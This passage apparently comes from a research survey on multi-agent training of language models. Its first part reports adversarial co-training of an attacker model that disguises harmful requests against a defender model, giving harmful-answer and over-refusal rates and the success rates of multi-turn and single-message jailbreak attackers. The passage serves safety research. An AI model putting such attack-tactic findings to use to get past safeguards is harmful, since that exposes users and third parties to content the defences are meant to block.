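| Fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Co-trained attacker | 5.4% | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Co-trained attacker and conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Co-training led to fewer harmful answers in both comparisons, but also to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. Some of the benefit may come from more training, because co-training used about 50% more samples than training on fixed attacks. On another set of disguised requests, the two versions with added conversations gave harmful answers at about the same rate, 10.6% for the co-trained defender and 10.4% for the other.

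The ranking was reversed during training. The defender that faced fixed attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers and handled refusals better than the co-trained one. Its high success rate meant only that it had nothing left to learn from its training set. The co-trained defender looked worse because its attacker kept changing.

The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With a co-trained defender, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once an attacker finds a weakness in a fixed defender, it can keep succeeding with the same tactic.

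Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives safe answers to every request. The proof relies on refusals always earning zero. Since the defender could refuse everything, it must earn at least zero at equilibrium. The attacker's requests are already the worst ones for the defender, so no other request can give the defender less than zero on average. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge. As with MAESTRO's guarantee, training may never reach the equilibrium.

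Tests with new attackers suggest that co-training helped the 14B defender less against attacks that develop over a conversation than against single-message attacks. The success rate of an automated attacker that plans over several turns fell only from 76% to 66%, while that of an attacker that refines a single message roughly halved, from 21.8% to 10.8%. This may be because the attacker in training sends only one message per game.

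### Co-players and problem-setters

Some training systems use a second language model only to write tasks, which makes it a *problem-setter* rather than a co-player. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a single-agent environment as one where only one agent's actions influence what happens next. By this definition, a student model solving a programming exercise is in a single-agent environment, even if another model wrote the exercise.

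In curriculum notation, a problem-setter chooses the environment $\theta$, while a co-player supplies the policy $\pi_{-i}$ that acts inside it. A developer can tell which role a model plays by fixing the task and replacing that model. If the student's expected return can change, the model is a co-player.

| Second model | Role | Can replacing it change the return on a fixed task? |
|---|---|---|
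| Writes programming exercises, as in Absolute Zero | Problem-setter | No |
| Writes mazes as code, as in *COvolve* | Problem-setter | No |
| Plays the other side in Kuhn poker | Co-player | Yes |
| Plays the customer in τ-bench | Co-player | Yes |
| Judges whether an answer is harmful | Part of the reward | Yes, but it takes no actions in the task |

The judge is an exception to the replacement test. It can change the return without acting in the environment, so replacing the judge changes the scoring rules.

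How long a score remains valid depends on whether a model writes the task or takes part in it. A stored programming exercise stays the same when its writer improves, so its score goes out of date only as the student changes. The score of a stored negotiation task can also go out of date when the co-player changes, for instance after a model update.

The attacker in *Chasing Moving Targets* is a borderline co-player. If the environment is the original request, the attacker is a co-player, because a different attacker would rewrite that request differently. But the attacker sends one message and never reacts to the defender, so a developer could save the message and reuse it like any other task. An attacker that replies to the defender's answers is a co-player whether the environment is the original request or the rewritten one, because its next message depends on what the defender did.

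### No joint curriculum for language models yet

As of October 2026, no published method seems to select language-model tasks and co-players as pairs, as MAESTRO does for maps and opponents. SPIRAL varies the game, but its opponent is always the current model. Phan and colleagues train each agent with one fixed simulator. *RISED* selects among tasks from different environments but not among co-players.

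One obstacle is the number of conversations required. UserRL's environments come with 3,426 training tasks. Trying each task eight times with each of nine simulators would take about 247,000 conversations, and the estimated success rate for each pair of task and simulator would still have a standard error of up to 18 percentage points.

An approach that takes less compute would be to draw a simulator at random for each group of attempts and record the success rate for that combination of task and simulator. All attempts in a group should use the same simulator. If a group instead had four attempts with an easy user, which all succeeded, and four with a difficult user, which all failed, the mean reward would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so GRPO would give the first four an advantage of about 1 and the others about −1. The agent may have behaved equally well in all eight, but training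 would reinforce whatever it happened to say to the easy user. SPIRAL's separate averages for each role address a similar problem.

Selecting tasks and simulators together would be worthwhile only if the most useful simulator differs from task to task. The contrast between customer service and guessing games suggests that it might, since a simulated user who answers only what the agent asks could be ideal practice for one task and make another nearly impossible. Benchmark averages can't show whether this happens, but success rates for several simulators on each of a few dozen tasks could, with enough repeats to separate real differences from chance.
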